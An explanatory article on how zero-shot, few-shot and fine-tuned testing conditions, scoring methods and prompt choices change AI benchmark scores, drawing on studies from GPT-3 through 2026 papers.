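# Comparing AI benchmark scores from zero-shot, few-shot and fine-tuned tests

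## What are zero-shot, few-shot and fine-tuned scores?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. MMLU, one of the best known, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and a model's score is the percentage of test questions it gets right. The same language model can earn several quite different scores on the same questions, depending on what testers show it and what training they give it beforehand. The terms zero-shot, few-shot and fine-tuned name the three classic choices. More generally, a regime is the set of conditions behind a score: the training the model had for the task, the contents of the prompt (the text the model reads), and the tools and computation it could use.

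The kind of model matters too. Developers first train a base model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. Because it continues text, it may not answer a bare question. Further training on instructions paired with good responses turns it into an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chatbots.

### The three regimes

The terms zero-shot, few-shot and fine-tuned come largely from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. The paper defined fine-tuning as updating a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, on labelled examples of the task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands. Few-shot testing leaves the weights unchanged and puts some solved examples in the prompt. GPT-3 could read 2,048 tokens (word fragments) at a time, which left room for 10 to 100 examples. One-shot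 testing gives a single example, and zero-shot testing gives no examples, only an instruction or the question itself.

To show the difference, the table gives one MMLU question, slightly reworded, in each regime. The question is a school algebra problem about invented units from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the benchmark.

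| Regime | Before the test | What the model reads at the test |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | No training on the task | A line announcing multiple-choice questions on high school mathematics, then: "If 4 daps make 7 yaps and 5 yaps make 3 baps, how many daps make 42 baps? (A) 28 (B) 21 (C) 40 (D) 30. Answer:" |
| Few-shot | No training on the task | The same opening line, then up to five solved questions, such as "How many whole numbers run from 25 to 100? (A) 75 (B) 76 (C) 22 (D) 23. Answer: B", then the daps question |
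| Fine-tuned | Training on thousands of multiple-choice questions with their answers | Usually the daps question alone |

Solved examples show the format of an answer as well as its content. Without them, it can be unclear what the tester wants. Brown and colleagues called zero-shot testing "unfairly hard" in some cases because even a person asked for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash would not know which columns to include. The researchers presented the regimes as different problem settings rather than competing ways to measure the same thing.

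### From shared training sets to agents

Before general-purpose models, researchers built a system for one task and trained it on that task's own dataset (Groeneveld, Awadalla and colleagues, 2023, *Catwalk*). *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) turned fine-tuning into a public contest with nine English language-understanding tasks, whose training sets ranged from 634 to 393,000 examples. Competitors ran their systems on the test questions and uploaded the answers to a scoring website. The correct labels for some tasks stayed private. Everyone had the same task data, but the organisers also allowed outside data and recommended some, so preparation was similar but not identical.

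Scores on GLUE rose quickly. OpenAI's first GPT scored 72.8 and Google's BERT 80.2, and by July 2019 the leading system had reached 88.4, above the 87.1 estimated for non-expert humans. In response, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) compiled eight tasks for *SuperGLUE*, most of them new and harder, but still included only tasks with existing public training data.

In 2020, Brown and colleagues broke with this practice by testing GPT-3 without fine-tuning it. They objected to having to collect a large labelled dataset for every new task, and they worried that a model tuned on a narrow dataset would learn the dataset's quirks and score higher than its ability warranted. MMLU, from the same year, had no large training set, and Hendrycks and colleagues set aside five questions per subject as examples for the prompt. Few-shot prompting became the convention, though the number of examples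 varied by benchmark. A popular Hugging Face leaderboard used 5 for MMLU, 10 for HellaSwag (choosing the best continuation of a passage) and 25 for ARC (school science), according to *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024).

Instruction tuning then made it practical to leave the examples out. FLAN, an early instruction-tuned model, beat the larger GPT-3 in more than 80% of zero-shot evaluations, according to *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026). Researchers still run few-shot tests, partly to see what difference the examples make. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark on bias in news articles, tested six frontier models with 0, 3 and 10 examples and kept the rest of the prompt the same. Few-shot tests are also used for base models. *WRAP++* (2026) used five examples throughout, explaining that base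 models cannot reliably follow formatting instructions without them. But base models are starting to be tested zero-shot too. *No Second Run* (2026), a November report on a new 30-billion-parameter model, did this on 11 of 13 benchmarks. The new model's pre-training data included question-and-answer pairs, which probably help it answer questions without examples but also make it a different sort of base model from GPT-3.

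For the strongest current models, the test conditions that vary most are reasoning settings, tools and the scaffold. The scaffold, which many papers call a harness, is the software around a model that supplies prompts, tools and a working loop. Anthropic reported that its earlier models needed a complex helper harness to play Pokémon, whereas Claude Fable 5 finished a Pokémon game from raw screenshots. A table listing only how far each model got would hide that difference. In coding, *Before They Can Solve* (2026) attributes its agent-based scores to the model and harness together, and warns against comparing them across agent formats.

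### How an answer becomes a score

There are two common ways to score multiple-choice questions. In the lettered format, the prompt lists all the options, and the tester checks which letter the model assigns the highest probability as the next token. In cloze scoring, the prompt leaves out the list. The tester places each answer text in turn after the question (for the daps problem, "28", "21", "40" and "30") and picks the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. Every extra token lowers the probability of a text, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. To compensate, testers usually divide the logarithm of the probability by the answer's length, or compare the answer's probability with what it would be without the question.

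Cloze scoring suits small base models, which have often learned something about the answer but cannot yet connect it to a letter. It fails on options such as "none of the above", which make no sense without the other options. Switching between cloze and letter scoring can change a score substantially. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) cites published scores for Meta's Llama3-8B on the harder part of ARC of 60.2% on a leaderboard that used cloze scoring and 78.6% in Meta's own document, which used letters. Both tests put 25 examples in the prompt. Rankings can change too. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) scored six small Norwegian base models under two five-shot set-ups and got largely opposite orders. The set-ups differed in answer format and several other scoring details.

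Instruction-tuned models usually write out a response, from which a program extracts the answer. The response can include a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning that the model writes before its answer. For the daps problem, the reasoning would be that 42 baps make 70 yaps, and 70 yaps make 40 daps. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) obtained such reasoning by including it in the solved examples. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) got much of the benefit with no examples, by adding the sentence "Let's think step by step". On GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematics word problems, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 scored 10.4% zero-shot and 15.6% with eight ordinary examples. It scored 40.7% zero-shot with the added sentence, and 48.7% with eight examples that spelled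 out their reasoning. The reasoning raised the score far more than the examples did, so "zero-shot" and "few-shot" are incomplete descriptions of a test.

The number of attempts is another thing the labels leave out. Pass@1 is the share of tasks a model solves in a single attempt, while pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested OpenAI's Codex on 164 programming problems; it solved 28.8% with one attempt and 70.2% with 100. To estimate pass@k they drew n attempts per problem, counted the c correct ones, and averaged this quantity over the problems:

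pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n all fail. If one of four attempts is correct, pass@1 is 25% and pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

Choosing the best of several attempts requires a way to tell which one is right. In a study by Chen and colleagues, a further-tuned version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems in one attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 77.5% when the tester used the benchmark's own tests to choose among them, and 44.5% when the tester chose the attempt with the highest average token probability. Majority voting doesn't require knowing which attempt is right, because the tester samples many chains of thought and takes the most frequent final answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) used 40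 samples per question. Voting raised the score of Google's PaLM on GSM8K from 56.9% to 74.4%, according to the comparison table in Kojima and colleagues. The gap between one attempt and several remains large for recent models. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) reports a pass@1 of 33% and a pass@3 of 50% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on agentic coding.

### Correcting for guessing

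A model that picks at random among four options will get about 25% right, so a score of 25% on MMLU is evidence of no knowledge at all. The usual correction puts chance at zero and a perfect score at one:

corrected score = (score − chance) / (maximum − chance)

Hendrycks and colleagues reported that the largest GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU with few-shot prompts and about 37.7% zero-shot. Correcting for the 25% expected from guessing changes the few-shot score to (43.9 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 25.2%, and the zero-shot score to 16.9%. The few-shot score is about one sixth higher than the zero-shot score before the correction and about one half higher after it. Qian and colleagues also set any score below chance to zero.

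Correcting for guessing matters most when benchmarks have different numbers of options. A raw score of 60% becomes 47% on a four-option test but only 20% on a yes-or-no test. The correction does not account for whether the score was zero-shot, few-shot or fine-tuned.

### Three things a score can measure

Much of the disagreement over which regime is fair comes from people wanting different things from a score.

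Direct evaluation measures how a model performs as released, with no further training, so it suits anyone about to use the model. Whatever the developers did beforehand counts toward the score, including training the model on similar questions, because users benefit from that training too.

Scores are more useful to a researcher comparing two training methods, or two base models that others will adapt, if the models were prepared equally before the test. GLUE offered a rough version of this comparison. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues deliberately equalized preparation by fine-tuning 56 base models on the same task data before testing them, because the models' original training can include very different amounts of hidden practice.

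The third quantity is the best performance anyone has obtained from a model, using any prompt, scaffold or number of attempts. It is the natural measure of what a model could do for a determined user. It depends on elicitation, the effort someone put into getting the best performance from the model, so a low score may only mean that nobody tried hard.

One document can contain all three. *No Second Run* tests base models directly, compares them again after the same fine-tuning, and reports the best result over several set-ups for one rival, Gemma-4-26B-A4B. A single set of weights can also have two legitimate scores. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share the same weights, but in a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from company documents, Mythos 5 scores 88.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, and Fable 5 scores 84.3. In Fable 5, a safety filter sometimes hands a task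 to an older model partway through, so 84.3 describes the product and 88.0 is closer to what the weights can do. The same table lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 83.4 "with Codex CLI", OpenAI's own coding scaffold.

Whether two scores are comparable therefore depends on which of these quantities the reader wants to know. In MMLU's first results table, GPT-3 scored 43.9% few-shot, while UnifiedQA, a much smaller model that its developers had fine-tuned on other question-answering datasets, scored 48.9%. That was a sound comparison for someone choosing between the two systems as they stood in 2020. It didn't show which model would do better after the same preparation, because nobody had given GPT-3 the same training.

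## Do examples in the prompt raise or lower a score?

When GPT-3 came out, solved examples in the prompt usually raised scores. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Brown and colleagues measured 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with a full few-shot prompt. On CoQA, where the model answers a series of questions about a passage and is scored on word overlap with a reference answer, the figures were 81.5, 84.0 and 85.0. The researchers also trained smaller versions and found that the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores often grew with model size, which they took as a hint that larger models are better at picking up a task from the prompt.

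Today's models are much larger, but in recent experiments they have not consistently gained more from examples. In one experiment, the same two examples raised one model's score by 0.34 and lowered another's by 0.27, on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Gains, losses and changes of rank

That experiment, from July 2026, is reported in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026). Five models sorted 200 news articles into four categories: world, sports, business, and science and technology. Each model did the task with 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 solved examples in the prompt. The scores are F1 values, which fall when a model puts articles in a category where they don't belong or misses articles that do belong there. The table leaves out the three-example runs.

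| Model | No examples | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

Llama 3.3 70B had the best score of the five models with no examples and the worst with two, then recovered part of the loss with five examples. Llama 3.1 8B's score instead rose sharply with one example and fell sharply with eight. The gains for Gemini and GPT-4o-mini are small enough to be chance, and Dwivedi and Soni estimate that confirming them would take at least 700 articles.

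Some of the trouble with Llama 3.3 70B came from extracting its answers. The prompt asked for only the category name, but when it included examples, the model often wrote whole sentences. The researchers' first extraction program found no category in 62% of responses to prompts with two examples and 76% with five, which gave the five-example run a score of 0.256. A second program cut the unreadable responses to 2% or fewer and raised that score to 0.785. The table uses scores from the second program.

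Dwivedi and Soni conclude that the remaining drop is real misclassification, but some of it may not be. The second program takes the first category word in a response as the answer, so a sentence that mentions the world economy before "business" would count as "world". The experiment also cut every response off after 20 tokens, and the paper's own sample of a wordy response is longer than that. In addition, one, two or three examples cannot cover all four categories, which may bias a model toward the categories shown. The study used one dataset and one fixed set of examples, so it is good evidence that examples can lower a score but weak evidence about how any particular model will behave.

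Rankings also changed in a larger test. For *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?*, Lai, Zheng and colleagues (2025) wrote and collected 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images from materials science, such as electron micrographs of steel. GPT-4o led with no examples, at 59.1%. Llama 4 Maverick led with two, at 66.9%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with four, at 68.5%. A table that mixed shot counts could therefore have put any of these three models first. Examples didn't always raise scores. Claude fell from 57.7% with no examples to 53.9% with two, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B lost more than six points with two. The models in both experiments are now small or old, so the strongest current systems may not show swings of this size.

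### Examples show what the task is

The two parts of the materials benchmark show unusually clearly how examples can supply what an instruction leaves out. Lai and colleagues made 506 of the questions by applying a template to the labels in existing collections of micrographs, so the same question and the same possible answers recur many times. They had GPT-4o write the other 994 about individual figures in published articles, and experts then reviewed those questions.

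On the template questions, two examples raised GPT-4o's score from 52.2% to 69.0%, and 16 examples raised it to 73.5%. On the questions about individual figures, two examples left its score unchanged at about 62.5%. This is probably because an example from the same collection shows what a label such as a particular steel structure looks like in a picture, while an example about another article's figure shows little more than the question's layout.

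In the first case, the examples may have taught the model something new. In the others, they probably just helped it recognize a task it already knew. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open which of these happened in GPT-3. The difference affects how to read a score, because a few-shot result on the template questions partly measures how quickly a model learns unfamiliar labels, which a zero-shot result does not measure.

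### Examples fix the form of the answer

A model can also lose points for a correct answer if the scoring program does not accept its format. Base models are especially prone to this. *FEWMMBENCH* (Dogan, Kesen and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 small models on questions about images, with zero, four and eight examples. Every question had between two and four options, so guessing would earn at least 25%. With no examples, the base versions of Qwen2-VL 2B and xGen-MM scored 18.4% and 15.8%. Scores below chance suggest that many responses contained no usable answer.

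Testing without examples can exaggerate the difference between two models. With no examples, the base version of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL scored 36.2% and the instruction-tuned version scored 76.0%. With four randomly chosen examples, they scored 79.1% and 80.2%. Nearly all of the original 40-point gap came from a difference in answering as asked rather than in understanding images. Examples don't always close the gap, however. Four examples raised the xGen-MM base model's score only to 38.4%, while its instruction-tuned version scored about 69%.

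Models that already follow instructions have less need for examples, and adding them can lower the score. LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, an instruction-tuned model with 8 billion parameters, fell from 74.8% to 68.0% with four examples. Dogan and colleagues found that, across the benchmark, instruction-tuned models gained little from examples and sometimes scored lower. Examples that resembled the question worked about as well as random ones, and eight were no more reliable than four.

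Examples can still help an instruction-tuned model. The score of one such model, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from 0.525 to 0.865 with a single news article as an example. The example seems to have taught the model how to reply, since one article gives very little information about how to tell four categories apart. In support of this explanation, Dwivedi and Soni cite an older experiment by Min and colleagues, in which replacing the correct labels in the examples with random ones did little harm on several classification tasks. If the labels can be wrong, much of the benefit must come from the format and the kind of text in the examples.

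### Examples set the length of the reasoning

Models tend to imitate the length of the example answers in the prompt. If the examples give only the final answer, a model may do the same on a problem it could only have solved by working through the steps.

*DEEPSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested models in 12 Southeast Asian languages. Its zero-shot prompts for mathematics and science told the model to reason step by step. Adding three examples that contained only final answers noticeably lowered scores on both subjects. The researchers suggest that the bare answers suppressed the reasoning. They did not repeat the test with reasoning written into the examples, but their explanation fits the earlier GPT-3 result on GSM8K, where examples with reasoning helped far more than ordinary ones. On question answering and summarising, where the main difficulty is producing the right kind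 of text, adding examples helped most of the models.

The length of the worked solutions in a prompt also affects scores. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a new base model, describes a test in which the developers varied this length on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Longer solutions generally raised scores, though individual models responded differently. On harder problems, the developers found that even worked examples could make a model reason less than it needed to, so they removed the examples and let each model decide how much to write.

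The report gives LiveCodeBench scores with and without examples in the prompt. LiveCodeBench is a benchmark of programming problems that require finding an algorithm. All scores are for a single attempt.

| Base model | One worked example | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B | 50.5% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 50.4% | 51.9% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 50.4% | 34.7% |

The three models are tied when the prompt includes one example, but without it they are spread over 26 points, with Yandex's own model well ahead. Yandex also changed how it chose tokens, taking the most probable one at every step in the one-example test and sampling at random in the zero-shot test. Its model had also been through a training stage devoted to long reasoning, which probably prepared it well for the zero-shot test. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, another base model, scored 38.1% with the example, but Yandex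 left it out of the zero-shot reasoning table because it scored close to zero in every setting they tried. So some recent base models still need an example before their scores reflect much of their ability.

Adding long, written-out reasoning to the examples can also lower scores, as it did in most cases in the image benchmark. InternVL2.5 4B scored 72.2% with four plain examples, 70.1% when reasoning was added to them and 46.0% with eight examples that included reasoning. Dogan and colleagues say that reasoning hurt every model they tested, but their results table has a few small gains, including one for Qwen2.5-VL 7B. A language model generated the reasoning, and people who checked a sample of 450 cases judged the final answer correct in 82%, so some of the prompts contained examples with mistakes.

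### A 38.7-point gain that examples erased

These effects can make a new method look much better than it is. Most language models write from left to right, but LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a masked diffusion model, starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps, beginning with those where it is most confident. Earlier research had found that this order delays words such as "therefore" and "because", so the model settles on an answer before writing out the argument.

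Aman (2026), in *LogicDiff*, tried to repair this without changing the model's weights. A small added classifier predicts what role each blank will play in the solution. The software then fills in the given facts first, followed by the linking words, the derived values and the conclusion. These are the results on GSM8K:

| Prompt | Token limit | Usual order | LogicDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 256 | 22.0% | 60.7% |
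| Eight examples with reasoning | 512 | 70.0% | 70.0% |

LogicDiff appears to be a large advance in mathematical reasoning in the first row, but it adds nothing in the second. Aman attributes this to the worked examples, which already lead the model to set out its reasoning in a sensible order and so leave LogicDiff nothing to correct. Aman took 30 problems that LLaDA had got wrong with no examples. Given eight examples, the unmodified model solved 29 of them and LogicDiff solved 27. LogicDiff sometimes made the model commit to a number too early, and in one case the model wrote 15 mph instead of 1.5.

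The eight-example test let the model write up to 512 tokens, twice the zero-shot limit, so some of the rise from 22% to 70% may come from fewer responses being cut off. A zero-shot run with 512 tokens would have separated the effect of the examples from that of the longer limit. The 38.7-point gain isn't affected, because both zero-shot runs had the same limit. In another of the paper's tables, the unmodified model scores about 78% with eight examples, which would put it ahead of LogicDiff.

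Calling the 60.7% score zero-shot is also a stretch, because although the prompt contained no solved problems, Aman had trained the classifier on 7,473 GSM8K solutions. On MATH-500, which the classifier had not trained on, the gain shrank to 5.6 points, from 23.6% to 29.2%. Aman attributes the smaller gain to the looser structure of harder problems. The lack of training on the task is at least as plausible an explanation, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

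### When "few-shot" draws on many examples

The choice of examples in a prompt, their order and their wording can each change the score. Dwivedi and Soni cite earlier work by Lu and colleagues in which reordering the examples alone changed accuracy by up to 30% in some models. A tester who tries many versions and keeps the best one will report a higher score under the same "few-shot" label.

In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021), Perez, Kiela and Cho argued that a score is not few-shot if the tester used many other labelled examples to choose the prompt. Suppose a tester puts five solved examples in the prompt but uses 1,000 other labelled questions to choose among 12 wordings. The prompt contains only five answers, but the choice of wording depends on all 1,005. Anyone with that many labelled questions could have trained a model on them, so the fair comparison is with a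 system trained on the same 1,005. Perez and colleagues called this tuned few-shot learning and reserved "true few-shot" for cases where the tester has only the few examples. They classed GPT-3's published results as tuned because its developers had compared phrasings and numbers of examples on validation data.

To measure how much the extra labels helped, the researchers tested nine models, from 82 million parameters up to the largest GPT-3, on 41 kinds of factual question, such as where a person was born. Each kind had about 12 possible wordings, and the researchers chose among them using only five examples. One of their methods was cross-validation, in which they put four of the examples in the prompt, measured how well the model predicted the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested the model on each example. They averaged over all 120 possible orders of the five examples so that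 a lucky order would not decide the result.

The wordings chosen this way scored 5 to 7 points below the best one on average, closing only 20 to 40% of the gap between a random wording and the best. For the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best wording 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random pick. Using up to 40 examples to choose the wording didn't clearly help the smaller models the researchers tested this way. Some of the 5 to 7 points may be luck, because the researchers used the same test questions to identify the best wording and to score it. Even so, the result shows that five examples give little information about which prompt is good.

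The same problem can create the appearance of progress. ADAPET, a method that fine-tunes a model on 32 examples per task, had a published average of 77.3 on SuperGLUE, just above the 76.8 of an older method, iPET. Its developers had used validation data to choose the training settings. When Perez and colleagues instead chose two of those settings by cross-validation on the 32 examples, the average was 73.0, slightly worse than picking the settings at random. Zero-shot scores can have the same problem. OpenAI's image classifier CLIP was known for recognising ImageNet categories without training on them, but its developers had tuned the prompts on ImageNet's training set of 1.28 million images, and reported that this tuning raised the score by about 5%.

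Perez and colleagues recommended that researchers count every labelled example that influenced any decision, and report all the prompts they tried. Few benchmark tables give that information, though Yandex does say that for standard reasoning benchmarks it selected worked examples that gave consistently strong results on several models. That is a reasonable way to compare base models, because it isn't designed to favour one of them. But someone with five solved problems and no answer key for the rest can't select examples this way, and should expect a lower score.

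## How does fine-tuning on a task change the score and its meaning?

In 2020, Brown and colleagues compared GPT-3's few-shot results on SuperGLUE with those of fine-tuned models. Given 32 solved examples per task, GPT-3 averaged 71.8. Google's BERT-Large, fine-tuned on the benchmark's 125,000 training examples, averaged 69.0, and the best fine-tuned system averaged 89.0.

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (weights), about 500 times as many as BERT-Large, so its narrow lead over BERT doesn't show that prompting works better than fine-tuning. The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On COPA, which asks for the cause or effect of an event, GPT-3 scored 92.0 and the best system 94.8. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4, no better than chance, while BERT-Large scored 69.6.

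Testing the same model zero-shot and after fine-tuning removes differences in model size from the comparison. An 8-billion-parameter model of the same type as Google's PaLM averaged 61.6 on SuperGLUE zero-shot and 80.7 after fine-tuning, according to *Towards Better Few-Shot and Finetuning Performance with Forgetful Causal Language Models* (2022). The fine-tuned score is also higher than the 78.8 listed for the full 540-billion-parameter PaLM tested zero-shot. The 80.7 is slightly inflated because it averages the highest validation scores the model reached on each task during training.

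### What a model learns from the examples

Fine-tuning can raise a model's score by teaching it anything that helps predict the labelled answers in the training examples. This includes the skill the benchmark is meant to test, but also the answer format, what the annotators meant by each label, and how often each label occurs.

Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, measured how far a prompted model falls short without this information. They took 24 published papers, most of which used a model trained for one task, and replaced each paper's model with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each answer option and needs no training on the task. They gave Jev the papers' own label definitions. Jev matched or beat the published method on only 4 of the 38 test sets where that method had been trained on the paper's labels, but on all 8 where the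 method had not.

The most common reason for a shortfall was a convention that the annotators followed but that was not clear from the label's name. In one hate-speech dataset, the label "Incitement to Violence" also covers posts that promote hate groups. Jev applied the label literally, to 85 posts, while the annotators applied it to 150. A model trained on the labels can learn this convention, and the points it gains measure agreement with these annotators more than a better understanding of hate speech.

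However, conventions that people can put into words explain only part of the gap. Šuppa and Kopčan raised Jev's score by 2.5 points by adding sentences that stated the conventions to its questions. Questions that an automatic search had optimized on labelled examples raised the score by 14.4 points. Label frequencies can matter too. On a dataset about the order of events in news stories, adjusting Jev's probabilities for each label raised its score from 54.3 to 60.0, with no change to the question.

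After fine-tuning, a model may have learned the labels well enough that listing them in the prompt no longer helps. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) tested small models fine-tuned on relation extraction, the task of finding how the people or things in a text are connected. They scored 3.2 points higher on average when the prompt left out the list of permitted relation labels.

### New ability or existing ability?

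A large gain from fine-tuning could mean that the model learned a new skill or that it already had the skill but didn't show it on the earlier test. Several recent experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains only small matrices added to them. In *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026), Qwen3-8B had to track variables through short programs made of assignments such as B = A. On 24-line programs, a small LoRA raised accuracy from 15.5% to 99.0%. Another LoRA, trained on code-style programs, also raised accuracy on assignments written in plain English from 0% to 94%, so the training had taught more than the format of the examples.

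Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, argue that a model usually has most of the ability a task needs before fine-tuning. They froze 18 models and trained only one vector (a list of numbers) per layer, which they added to the model's internal state in the same way for every question. Across 17 tasks, this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, while ordinary LoRA fine-tuning reached 74.5%. Since the added vectors are the same for every question, the frozen model itself must distinguish one question from another.

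The method also needed a base model that had already learned something relevant. Gröger and colleagues applied it to versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different stages of its original training. After training on 9 billion tokens, the vectors raised the model's accuracy on text classification from 57% to 86%. On science questions, the adapted model did no better than always giving the most frequent answer until the base model had been trained on about 105 billion tokens.

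Another of their results weakens the argument, because a model could also learn an arbitrary lookup table, which it could not have known beforehand, through the same kind of constant vector. The vector can therefore store some new information, so its success on a task doesn't prove that the model already had the whole ability. The OLMo results are better evidence, because the same training failed when the base model knew too little.

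### Small tuned models against large prompted ones

These gains explain how a small model can outscore a much larger one. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) found that small fine-tuned models beat prompted models 100 to 6,000 times their size at classifying armed-conflict events. Sorting reports into well-defined categories depends heavily on knowing the dataset's exact category boundaries and little on a large model's broad knowledge.

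The large models in that comparison included Gemini Flash and Claude Haiku, which were not their developers' strongest models. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, with five examples in the prompt. A fine-tuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters still beat it by 3.7 points on one dataset and 3.3 on another. The scoring program marked a response wrong if it could not parse it, so some of the lead may come from the tuned model's familiarity with the format.

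A prompted model sometimes outscores a fine-tuned one. In *The Few-shot Dilemma* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B beat a fine-tuned BERT model by 1% at classifying software requirements, with 10 to 20 examples in the prompt. But the researchers selected those examples by their wording from a larger labelled collection. Perez and colleagues count every label that influences the prompt, so by their standard this test also used many labels.

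### How many labelled examples does it take?

*Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification* (Pecher, Srba and Bielikova, 2024) tested eight models on eight datasets to find the break-even point, the number of labelled examples at which a small fine-tuned model overtakes a larger prompted one. Between 10 and 1,000 examples were often enough, and the average across all the models was about 100. The table shows how many labelled examples the best fine-tuned model, BERT or RoBERTa, needed to overtake the best prompted model.

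| Dataset | Task | Classes | To beat zero-shot | To beat few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIPS | What a user wants | 7 | 30 | 50 |
| TREC | Type of question | 6 | 30 | 250 |
| DBPedia | Topic | 14 | 40 | 50 |
| AG News | News category | 4 | 40 | 300 |
| MRPC | Do two sentences mean the same? | 2 | 350 | 375 |
| CoLA | Is a sentence grammatical? | 2 | 350 | 500 |
| SST2 | Positive or negative opinion | 2 | 350 | 9,000 |
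| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 2 | 4,250 | 5,000 |

Tasks with two classes needed far more labeled examples than the others, even though they have fewer classes to learn. Several of these tasks require comparing two texts or judging grammar, which a small model can't learn from a few dozen examples.

These are break-even points for average scores, and a single run can easily give the opposite result. Pecher and colleagues therefore also calculated a stricter break-even point, at which the tuned model's mean score minus one standard deviation exceeds the prompted model's mean plus one. Reaching it typically took two to three times as many labels. The tuned models never reached it against few-shot prompting on CoLA, BoolQ and SNIPS, even with the full training set. The researchers also used the same prompt for every model, developed on Mistral-7B. Better prompts for the other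 models might have raised the break-even points.

Newer prompted models can be harder for fine-tuned models to beat. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) compared one such model, Jev, with DeBERTa-v3-large, a small model that they fine-tuned on increasing numbers of labels. DeBERTa overtook Jev with 100 to 250 labels on hate speech, but needed 2,500 to 5,000 on HWU64, a dataset of 64 kinds of user request. On CLINC150, which has 150 kinds of request, it never clearly overtook Jev. The test offered only 3 to 22 options per question, always including the correct one, so it was easier than choosing among all 150.

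The score also depends on which model is fine-tuned. In the same study, a LoRA on the larger Qwen3.5-4B overtook Jev on every dataset with at most 2,500 labels, though only marginally on CLINC150. Šuppa and Kopčan also fine-tuned an even larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 500 labels. It closed a median 97% of the gap between Jev and the published methods, compared with 59% for small fine-tuned models. The 500 labels exclude the separate validation sets, which brought the total for Jev's own optimized questions to between 876 and 1,500.

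### Shortcuts in the training data

The main objection to fine-tuned scores is that they can rest on accidental patterns in a dataset. Training and test questions usually come from the same source, so a pattern that predicts the answers in one will often predict them in the other. A model that finds the pattern gets a high score without having the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Brown and colleagues raised this worry when they introduced GPT-3, and argued that the risk grows as models become more flexible and their training data becomes narrower.

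Natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, is an example. If two sentences share most of their words, the second often follows from the first, so a model can score well by measuring this overlap. Such a model will wrongly accept that "the judge thanked the lawyer" implies "the lawyer thanked the judge". Researchers built a challenge set called HANS to catch models that use such shortcuts.

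Earlier studies had found that prompted models handled unfamiliar data better than fine-tuned ones, but some had compared a prompted GPT-3 with a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a model one five-hundredth of its size. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) removed this size difference by testing both methods on the same seven OPT models from Meta, which have 125 million to 30 billion parameters. They gave each model the same number of examples for prompting as for fine-tuning. The main experiments used 16 examples and repeated each test with 10 different sets.

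Fine-tuning and prompting generalized about equally well, and fine-tuning was often ahead. After fine-tuning on RTE, a small inference dataset, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 11 points higher on HANS than it did with prompting. At 30 billion parameters, prompting was 2 points ahead. Much of fine-tuning's apparent weakness came from testing it on small models.

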